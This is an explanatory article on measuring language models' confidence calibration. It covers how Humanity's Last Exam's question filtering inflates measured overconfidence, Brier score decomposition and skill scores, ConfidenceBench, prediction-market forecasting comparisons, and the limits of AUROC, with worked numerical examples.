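Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is hard partly because its makers rejected questions that models could answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test of 2,500 expert-written questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported that leading models had low accuracy and poor calibration on it. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the test, contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified only if those models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and human reviewers chose the final questions from among them.

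Selecting only questions that a model got wrong can make a perfectly calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence and gets 700 of them right. An analyst keeps only the 300 questions the model missed. On those, its confidence is still 70% and its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 0.70. If the analyst had kept only the 700 questions the model got right, it would have looked underconfident by 30 percentage points.

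The model hasn't changed, and it had no information about which questions the analyst would keep. Its 70% confidence was accurate across all 1,000 questions. A forecaster who is sometimes wrong can't be calibrated on questions someone picked because she got them wrong, unless she knows they were picked that way.

HLE comes close to this extreme for the models used to filter its questions. These models can still score above zero because their answers can vary from one run to the next. A model that failed a question by bad luck during filtering may answer it correctly in the final test.

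For a model that wasn't used to filter the questions, the effect depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the models that were. Suppose a new model is also calibrated and 70% confident on the same 1,000 questions, and stays 70% confident on the 300 that the first model missed.

| Share of the 300 that the new model also misses | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 0 |
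| 50% | 150 | 20 points |
| 80% | 60 | 50 points |
| 100% | 0 | 70 points |

If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the new model misses 30% of the selected questions, the same as in the whole pool, and remains calibrated. In general, selection produces overconfidence equal to the new model's miss rate on the selected questions minus its miss rate on the whole pool.

We can expect models' mistakes to overlap, because a question that several models got wrong is probably hard, and because models may share training data and therefore misconceptions. But a new model can lower its confidence if it detects that a question is difficult. Bao and colleagues found that a model's answers vary more on problems other models fail, which suggests that sampled confidence falls at least somewhat on these problems.

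Errors in the answer key are another source of overlap. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is more likely to pass the filter. Later models that answer it correctly and confidently then appear overconfident. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article cites a July 2025 estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions may be wrong. The exam's makers reproduced part of this result. According to Scale Labs, they removed correctly reported errors before finalizing the set in April 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale AI, has since maintained a continually corrected version.

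Selection's share of today's models' calibration error is hard to estimate. A direct test would give the same models the final questions and a sample of submissions that failed the filter, matched by subject. Large errors can occur without selection, as in LifeEval, where overconfidence was almost 25 points. But a model's error on HLE can't be used to estimate how overconfident it is in ordinary use, where nobody has removed the questions that models answer correctly.

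When the benchmark appeared, every model it covered had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%, which Scale Labs calls strong evidence of confabulation or hallucination. The models did give many confident wrong answers on these questions. But the filter had favoured questions that produce wrong answers, so users can't infer from these figures how common such answers are elsewhere.

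### OpenAI's o3 and random confidence

In April 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 had a much lower calibration error on HLE than the company's earlier models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., 2025) investigates whether o3 really was better calibrated. It compares each model's RMS calibration error with the error the model would have if its answers had the same grades but random confidences between 0 and 100%.

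| Model, on HLE | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

The older models did far worse than random confidence. For o3, the difference from the random baseline wasn't statistically significant. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues found no strong visible relation between its confidence and accuracy. They point out that on a test where most models score low, simply stating lower confidence reduces calibration error.

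From o1 to o3, the difference between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 85 points to about 35. Lower confidence accounts for 38 points of that reduction and higher accuracy for 12. Both changes can happen without o3's confidence scores being any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The random baseline also varies with accuracy, although random confidence carries no information about any answer. Its expected value is easy to work out. If confidence is random, every group of answers has the same accuracy *a*, so the gap in a group with confidence *q* is *q* − *a*. The mean of the squared gap is the variance of *q*, which is 1/12 for an even spread between 0 and 1, plus the squared difference between the average confidence of 0.5 and *a*:

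RMS error = √(1/12 + (0.5 − *a*)²).

The error is lowest at 50% accuracy, where it is 29 points, and rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction.

For the four models in the table, this formula gives 41, 43, 47 and 51, which are four to six points higher than the published baselines. Han and colleagues' description of their method doesn't explain the difference. Sorting the answers into ten equal intervals changes the expected value by only about a tenth of a point, so grouping is not the reason.

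The published errors for o1 and o3-mini also seem too low, because an RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. That difference is 85 points for o1, but its published error is 83. For o3-mini, the difference is 82.6 and the published error is 80. Rounding can't explain these discrepancies. Leaving some of the most confident answers out of the sum would produce them and would also lower the random baselines, but Han and colleagues mention no such step. The published errors may therefore be a few points too low, which matters little for the comparison between o1 and o3 but does matter for the two-point difference between o3 and random confidence.

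A model's confidence can be informative even when its calibration error is worse than the random baseline. The hypothetical model from the three exams reports 90% confidence twice as often on right answers as on wrong ones, yet at 10% accuracy its RMS error is 0.516, while random confidence would give 0.493. Random confidence does better because it averages 50%, which on a hard exam is closer to the actual accuracy than the confidence most models report.

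The ranking reversed when Han and colleagues gave the same models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that the models answer with close to 100% accuracy.

| Model, on GSM8K | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |

The model with the lowest calibration error on HLE had by far the highest on GSM8K. Near-certainty greatly increased o1's calibration error on HLE, but it almost exactly matched o1's accuracy on GSM8K. Taken separately, the two tests would lead to opposite conclusions about which model's confidence to trust.

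Part of o3's calibration error on GSM8K came from the wording of the request. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3's average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, even though it didn't provide the explanations.

Comparing results on the two tests gives better evidence of self-knowledge than either test alone. From GSM8K to HLE, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29, while o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by only 7. Both models' confidence reflected some of the increase in difficulty, o3's more than o1's. Even o3's confidence adjusted much less than it did on LifeEval, where difficulty is easier to see.

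### Errors on HLE in November 2026

Models have improved greatly on HLE since then. On 24 November 2026, the highest accuracy on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, so HLE was no longer a question set that the top model mostly got wrong. Scale Labs listed 55 models and reported an RMS calibration error for 53 of them.

If a model always reports 100% confidence, its calibration error equals its error rate, which is 100 minus its accuracy. Comparing each model's calibration error with that figure gives a rough idea of how much of it reflects low accuracy combined with high confidence. The comparison below includes o3, the two highest-ranked models, and the models that Wikipedia and an earlier version of the *Humanity's Last Exam* article identify by the same scores.

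| Model | Accuracy | 100 minus accuracy | Calibration error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked model | 54.8 | 45.2 | 39 | 6 |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5 | 53.5 | 20 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 53.6 | 51 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38 | 18 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 59.4 | 50 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 63.8 | 47 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 65.6 | 46 | 20 |
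| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 68.4 | 49 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 75.6 | 67 | 9 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 79.7 | 34 | 46 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 91.7 | 79 | 13 |

A model that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration error equal to 100 minus its accuracy. All 53 models had a lower error than that, by 17 points on average, and 16 of them were lower by less than ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error was only about three points lower.

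Across the leaderboard, calibration error falls by about one point for each additional point of accuracy, with a correlation of −0.83. We would expect this pattern if every model reported the same average confidence, about 83%, regardless of its accuracy. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% all had calibration errors between 69 and 89.

Two OpenAI models fit this trend. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was almost 13 points higher than GPT-5 Pro's, and its calibration error was 11 points lower. The accuracy gain alone would have lowered the error by at least that much if average confidence had stayed the same.

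However, accuracy doesn't determine calibration error. Eight models scored between 17.8% and 21.7%, and their errors ranged from 34 to 72. More than a year after its release, o3 had a lower error than every other model on the leaderboard except the second-ranked one, although its accuracy was less than half that of the leading models.

The second-ranked model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are the clearest example of two models with similar accuracy but very different calibration errors. Their accuracies were 46.50% and 46.44%, with margins of error of about two points, and their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The second-ranked model's slightly wider margin suggests that Scale Labs scored it on about 100 fewer questions, which is too few to explain the 31-point difference. Since the two models were right about equally often, the difference must come from how they assigned confidence.

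At this accuracy, the formula gives an error of 29 for random confidence. The second-ranked model's error was lower, at 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was much higher, so a user who takes stated percentages literally would be misled far less by the second-ranked model. Its lower error doesn't establish that it is better at recognizing its own mistakes, because a model with the same accuracy that reported 66.5% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, would also have an error of 20.

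## The Brier score and the part set by accuracy alone

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have the same calibration error as a model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score can tell these two models apart. Its formula counts a right answer as an outcome of 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The best possible score is 0, which requires full confidence in every right answer and no confidence in any wrong one, and the worst is 1. Unlike ECE, the Brier score doesn't require sorting answers into groups.

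*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. In his example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, it rained three times, and the score was 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). The best constant forecast, 30% every time, would have scored 0.42 (0.21), a value that depends only on how often it rained.

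### Why honest confidence gets the best expected score

Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Suppose a model believes its answer has probability *q* of being right, and reports confidence *p*. If the answer is right, the squared error is (1 − *p*)², and if it is wrong, the squared error is *p*². The expected score is therefore

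*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's report does not affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. A model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

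This depends on squaring the difference. With the absolute difference, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%, so it would score best by exaggerating. ECE isn't proper either, which is why the constant forecast in Hartline and colleagues' example could score better than a forecaster who knew every probability.

Small errors in a forecast probability raise the expected Brier score only slightly. MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecast ten percentage points from the true probability raises it by 0.01.

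Propriety gives a model a reason to report its confidence honestly, but not to choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model can choose between an answer it considers 60% likely to be right and one it considers 5% likely. With honest confidence, it expects a Brier score of 0.24 for the first and about 0.05, which is better, for the second. It could get a perfect score by giving only answers it knows are wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A weather forecaster can't do this, because her forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

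### Murphy's decomposition

The algebra that shows the Brier score is proper also splits it into parts. Take a group of answers with the same confidence, conf, of which a share acc is right. Their average squared error is (conf − acc)² + acc(1 − acc). Averaged over all groups, the second part equals *a*(1 − *a*) minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy *a*. With *w* again standing for each group's share of all answers, this gives

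Brier score = Σ *w*(conf − acc)² − Σ *w*(acc − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) and called its three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error for the same groups, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in how often their answers are right. Uncertainty depends on accuracy alone and is largest, at 0.25, when a model gets half its answers right.

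In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains the terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The first is the original set. The second is recalibrated by replacing each confidence level with the share of answers that were right at that level. The third gives every answer the same confidence, *a*. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the original score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant ones, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecasts.

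For the invented model that always reports 90% or 30%, the terms are:

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.266 |
| Resolution | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.242 | 0.351 |
| Brier score after perfect recalibration | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.085 |

On the hardest exam, reliability accounts for about three quarters of the Brier score, and recalibration would lower the score from 0.351 to 0.085. A constant confidence of 10% would score 0.090, so the information in the recalibrated confidence improves the score by only 0.005. At 50% accuracy, the same confidence behaviour improves it by 0.042, about eight times as much. When nine in ten answers are wrong, a constant low confidence already has a small squared error on most of them, which leaves less room for improvement.

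After recalibration, the exam with 50% accuracy has by far the worst Brier score, even though it has the highest resolution. Its uncertainty is 0.16 higher than that of the other two exams, and its extra resolution offsets only a small part of that difference.

Recalibration doesn't change resolution as long as it keeps different confidence levels distinct. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who can tell the two kinds of case apart and says 90% or 10% accordingly scores 0.09. Recalibrating the constant forecast can't remove this difference of 0.16, because the forecast contains no information about which kind each case is.

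Murphy's formula is exact only when every answer in a group has the same confidence. Siegert shows that if an analyst puts 81% and 89% in the same interval, the terms can fail to add up to the actual Brier score. This is less of a problem when a model's stated confidences are round numbers than when the analyst uses sampled or internal probabilities.

Small samples cause a different error. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the usual estimate of the score after recalibration is too optimistic. In the extreme case, where every answer has its own confidence level, each group contains one answer, which is either right or wrong. The recalibrated score is then zero, even if the original confidence levels were random.

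Using another proper score wouldn't remove the dependence on accuracy, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score has a similar decomposition. The logarithmic score's uncertainty term, for example, is also highest at 50% accuracy.

### A straight line in accuracy

If confidence behaviour stays fixed, the Brier score changes with accuracy at a constant rate. The invented model's average squared error is 0.106 on right answers (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.49) and 0.378 on wrong ones (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.09). Since a share *a* of its answers is right,

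Brier score = 0.106*a* + 0.378(1 − *a*) = 0.378 − 0.272*a*.

Each 10-point increase in accuracy therefore lowers the Brier score by about 0.027, whether accuracy rises from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90%. For this model, ECE instead falls until accuracy reaches 82% and then rises.

Yang and colleagues prove that, of any two models with the same confidence behaviour, the more accurate one has the better Brier score whenever the average squared error is smaller on right answers than on wrong ones. They expect most real models to meet this condition, because models are more confident in their right answers and still too confident in their wrong ones.

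If a model is very underconfident, its Brier score can get worse as its accuracy rises. For a constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a*, Yang and colleagues' formula for the score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). At 90% confidence, the score is 0.81 − 0.8*a*, which improves quickly with accuracy. At 30%, it is 0.09 + 0.4*a*, so every additional right answer makes it worse. At 50%, it is 0.25 at every level of accuracy.

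A difference in accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model always claims complete certainty and gets 82% of answers right. Its Brier score is 0.180, slightly better than the 0.188 of the invented model, which gets 70% right. The always-certain model scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. If both models were equally accurate, the invented model would score better, with 0.155 to 0.180 at 82% accuracy and 0.188 to 0.300 at 70%.

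### Scoring a model against its own accuracy

Forecasters often adjust for the base rate by turning the Brier score into a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. If the reference always states the model's accuracy, its Brier score is the uncertainty term, and

Skill score = 1 − Brier score / [*a*(1 − *a*)].

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and one that does as well as the reference scores 0. In Murphy's terms, the skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. The invented model scores −0.48 at 90% accuracy, 0.03 at 50% and −2.90 at 10%.

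A model's skill score can be negative even when its confidence is informative. This model's score is negative on two of the exams because its poor calibration raises the Brier score by more than its resolution lowers it. After perfect recalibration, its skill scores would be 0.08, 0.17 and 0.06, which still differ even though its confidence behaviour is the same across exams.

The reference score also differs between models. Rain forecasters who cover the same days share a reference score because the weather determines the base rate. When a language model rates its own answers, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so the reference score changes with how many answers it gets right. When the invented model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, its skill score rises from −0.48 to 0.03, even though its Brier score gets worse.

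MacKay argues that dividing by the uncertainty can't make scores comparable between sets of events with different base rates. His example is rain in two places, where it falls on half of all days in one and on one day in ten in the other. The uncertainty is 0.25 in the first place and 0.09 in the second. Dividing by it also rescales the penalty for a mistake, so a ten-percentage-point error on every forecast lowers the skill score by 0.04 in the wetter place and by 0.11 in the drier one.

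Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that when the reference is taken from the same results it is used to judge, the skill score also stops being strictly a proper score, because its denominator depends on the outcomes. This problem disappears as the sample grows, but the references still differ between models.

### ConfidenceBench and a fixed baseline

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, compares every model with the same baseline. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The baseline is the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence, which is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

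The researchers ran each of 15 models on the questions three times. They also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of their results, along with skill scores calculated from them. The models in the table never refused to answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
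| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score, but Gemini's uncertainty term is 0.039 lower because its accuracy is higher. Opus offsets this with better calibration, better resolution or both, so its skill score is much higher.

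But the skill score also ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Sonnet is less accurate and its Brier score is 0.042 worse. A user choosing between the two models would have little reason to follow that ranking. The volunteer has the highest skill score in the table but was less accurate than either top model.

The fixed baseline avoids this problem, but a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than it. Uncertainty is above the baseline of 0.1875 whenever accuracy is between 25% and 75%. A model that gets half its answers right and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, worse than someone guessing at random. Guessers score well partly because they can be sure that most of their answers are wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, also slightly worse than the baseline, though it got two thirds of the questions right and scored better than it would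 have with a constant confidence of 67.3%.

A fixed baseline also requires a rule for questions a model doesn't answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or an unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence. If they left these responses out, a model could improve its apparent calibration by refusing the hardest questions. Under their rule, each refusal has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, so refusing helps a model only on questions where it would otherwise score worse.

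The rule scores every refusal as if the model couldn't answer correctly, which isn't always true. Most refusals were on the questions about exact wording, and most of those were related to copyright. A model that could give the next word of a novel but refuses gets the same expected score as one that couldn't. This matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which had the highest refusal rate, at 18.7%.

### Paired differences on shared questions

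Prediction markets allow a cleaner comparison because a model's forecast can't change whether the event happens. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models saw only the text of each question and gave the probability of "yes". All the questions had already been settled, but about half were settled on or after 30 June 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen those results in training.

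A constant forecast of the overall share of "yes" outcomes had a Brier score of 0.216 on these later questions. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, or skill scores of about 0.11 to 0.15. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. The reference score is almost the same for every model, so the skill score ranks the models in the same order as the Brier score.

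The base rate can still mislead in comparisons between periods. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus scored 0.207 on events that settled by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on later ones, whose outcomes it could not have memorized. Uncertainty fell by 0.018 between the two periods, which more than accounts for the improvement of 0.014. Calibration improved while resolution worsened, and the skill score fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10.

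To compare two models, Li and colleagues take the difference between their squared errors on each question that both answered, then average these differences:

Paired difference = average of [(*p*_A − *o*)² − (*p*_B − *o*)²]

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two forecasts, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The margin of error is estimated by drawing 10,000 new samples from the same questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time.

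The comparison uses only shared questions because the models didn't fail at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable forecasts for 1,152 of the 1,502 later questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them. If the missing questions were unusually hard or easy, comparing the two models' overall scores would be unfair. Filling the gaps with 50% or with the model's average forecast would also introduce bias.

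When two models have answered the same questions, pairing their scores by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. This usually narrows the margin of error without changing the difference between their average scores. If both models give the same forecast on a question, their scores on it are equal whatever the outcome, so a surprising result doesn't affect the comparison. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard deviation of their average paired difference over 100 questions is at most 0.01. A gap of more than 0.02 would then be hard to attribute to luck.

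This precision let Li and colleagues detect fairly small differences. The larger Qwen model scored 0.024 better than the smaller one, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.035. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. The outcomes are the same for both models in a pair, so the uncertainty terms cancel and the difference in scores comes only from reliability and resolution.

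The terms don't cancel when each model rates its own answers. The questions are the same, but each forecast is now about whether that model's answer is right, which can be true for one model and false for the other. Pairing controls for the questions but not for accuracy, unless an analyst also matches or reweights the answers to equalize it.

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question exam and always report 90% confidence. Model A gets 800 right and Model B gets 600 right. Both are right on the same 550 questions and wrong on the same 150, so their squared errors on those 700 are identical. Only A is right on another 250, where its squared error is 0.80 lower than B's, and only B is right on the remaining 50, where A's is 0.80 higher. The paired difference in Brier score is (50 − 250) × 0.80 / 1,000 = −0.16 in A's favour, even though both models report the same confidence whether they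 are right or wrong. A longer exam would narrow the margin of error around −0.16 but would not move the difference closer to zero.

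## Measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers

Differences in accuracy affect a comparison of two models' Brier scores even when their answers are paired by question. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness.

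### AUROC on the three exams

On the hardest of the three invented exams, the model gets 100 answers right and 900 wrong, which makes 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 43,200 pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%. In 7,200 the confidences are reversed, and the other 39,600 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (43,200 + 19,800) / 90,000 = 0.70.

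The same calculation with shares instead of counts is

AUROC = 0.8 × 0.6 + ½(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.70.

The model's AUROC is 0.70 on all three exams because the formula for AUROC doesn't include accuracy. Across the same exams, the model's ECE ranges from 0.144 to 0.464 and its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.351.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off is lowered. This model's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1), and the area under it is also 0.70.

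This result holds only if the model keeps giving high confidence to the same shares of its right and wrong answers. Suppose that on a harder exam the model gave 90% confidence to only 60% of its right answers, but still to 40% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would fall to 0.60. Bao and colleagues found that models answer hard problems less consistently, even ones they solve, which suggests that AUROC can fall in this way when confidence is estimated by repeated sampling.

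### What a good AUROC leaves open

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so changing the model's "90%" to 18% and its "30%" to 4% would almost perfectly calibrate it on the hardest exam and leave AUROC at 0.70. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that neither good separation nor good calibration implies the other. A user also can't tell from AUROC alone how often a confident answer is right, because by Bayes' rule that depends on accuracy too.

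AUROC doesn't depend on the size of a difference in confidence either. A model that gives its right answers 99.2% confidence and its wrong ones 99.1% has a perfect AUROC, but a user who sees both as "99%" can't tell them apart. Confidence often falls in a narrow range. In a benchmark of 685,000 long answers to scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one answer option.

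Accuracy also affects how precisely an analyst can estimate AUROC. A standard approximation by the statisticians Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error for *R* right and *W* wrong answers, where *A* is the AUROC:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*R* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*W* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*RW*)

with *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.016 with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and 0.030 with 100 right and 900 wrong. Both exams have 1,000 questions, but on the harder one every comparison relies on the same 100 right answers. If two models each got 100 of 1,000 questions right, a difference in AUROC of less than about 0.08 could easily be chance, treating their results as independent.

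The approximation assumes that confidence varies smoothly. The invented model has only two confidence levels, and its exact standard errors are somewhat smaller, at 0.014 and 0.022.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to agree with itself on right answers and disagree with itself on wrong ones, with no reward for being right. Its accuracy fell to about 3%, and its AUROC then swung between 0.84 and 0.99 as training continued. They attribute the swings to the very small number of right answers. With 30 right answers in 1,000, the approximation gives a standard error of 0.038 at an AUROC of 0.90, so sampling noise alone could produce swings of roughly the size they saw.

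### A predictor that knows only the difficulty

A model can get a high AUROC without assessing its answers at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's difficulty at random between 0 and 1, and made each answer right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. They then scored four ways of assigning confidence:

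| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if it is wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One minus the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0% or 100% at random, with 100% likelier on easier questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The difficulty-only predictor does well on all three measures, even though it gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence. Right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones, so a randomly drawn right answer usually has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Among the ten answers to any one question, the predictor's AUROC is 0.50.

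Xia and colleagues call such a predictor uninformative in practice, which is too strong. It would be very useful to someone who asks many questions once each and wants to know which answers to check, though it is useless for choosing between several answers to the same question. It also needn't involve self-knowledge, since another model or a person might judge a question's difficulty just as well.

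The mix of questions can therefore change AUROC even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example of the hard–easy effect, a calibrated model got 80% of 500 easy questions and 20% of 500 hard ones right, and correctly recognized three quarters of each kind as easy or hard. Among the easy questions, it reported 65% confidence on 75% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so its AUROC was 0.50. Its AUROC on the hard questions alone was also 0.50. Across all 1,000 questions, 65% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones had the higher confidence, so AUROC was 0.65.

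Mixing easy and hard questions raises AUROC only if the model is more confident on the easier ones. If the invented model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong answers, were distributed the same way on the easiest and hardest exams, combining the exams would leave its AUROC at 0.70. But most models are more confident on easier questions, so AUROC should be higher on a broad exam than on a uniformly hard one. A low AUROC on a benchmark with no easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would separate its right and wrong answers poorly in ordinary use.

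Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how much of AUROC comes from differences between questions. They sampled many responses to each question from five reasoning models, on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. One of their confidence signals was the gap between the model's scores for the likeliest and the twentieth-likeliest next word or word fragment, averaged over the response. Averaged over models and question sets, the results for this signal were:

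| Pairs of one right and one wrong response | Chance that the right one has higher confidence |
|---|---|
| To the same question | 0.583 |
| To different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs (AUROC) | 0.799 |

About 99% of the pairs were responses to different questions, so the overall AUROC barely measures how well the signal can choose between responses to the same question. For Gemma 4-26B, the overall AUROC was 0.763, but the same-question figure was 0.498, no better than chance.

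Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong contributed to this gap. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of questions by the model's average confidence on each. The question the model answered correctly more often had the higher average in 74.0% of pairs. This fell to 66.6% when they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses.

The distinction matters most for methods that use confidence to pick the best of several answers to a question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which proposes such a method, gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and reports exactly those figures as its confidence. Its AUROC on an equal mix would be 0.95, but its confidence can't help it choose an answer because every answer to a given question gets the same confidence. The paper therefore introduces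 a separate measure that compares only responses to the same question.

Stated confidence can help distinguish right from wrong answers even when difficulty is held constant. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts only within groups of equal difficulty, and found an average AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence over nine benchmarks and four models. This is much higher than Zhou and colleagues' 0.583, but the two studies used different tasks and confidence signals, so their results don't show how much better stated confidence would do on the same responses.

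### The precision–recall curve

A precision–recall curve is also plotted by varying the confidence cut-off, but precision depends on accuracy. Precision is the share of answers above the cut-off that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that are above it. With random confidence, precision equals the accuracy *a* at every cut-off, so the chance level for the area under the curve is *a* instead of 0.5.

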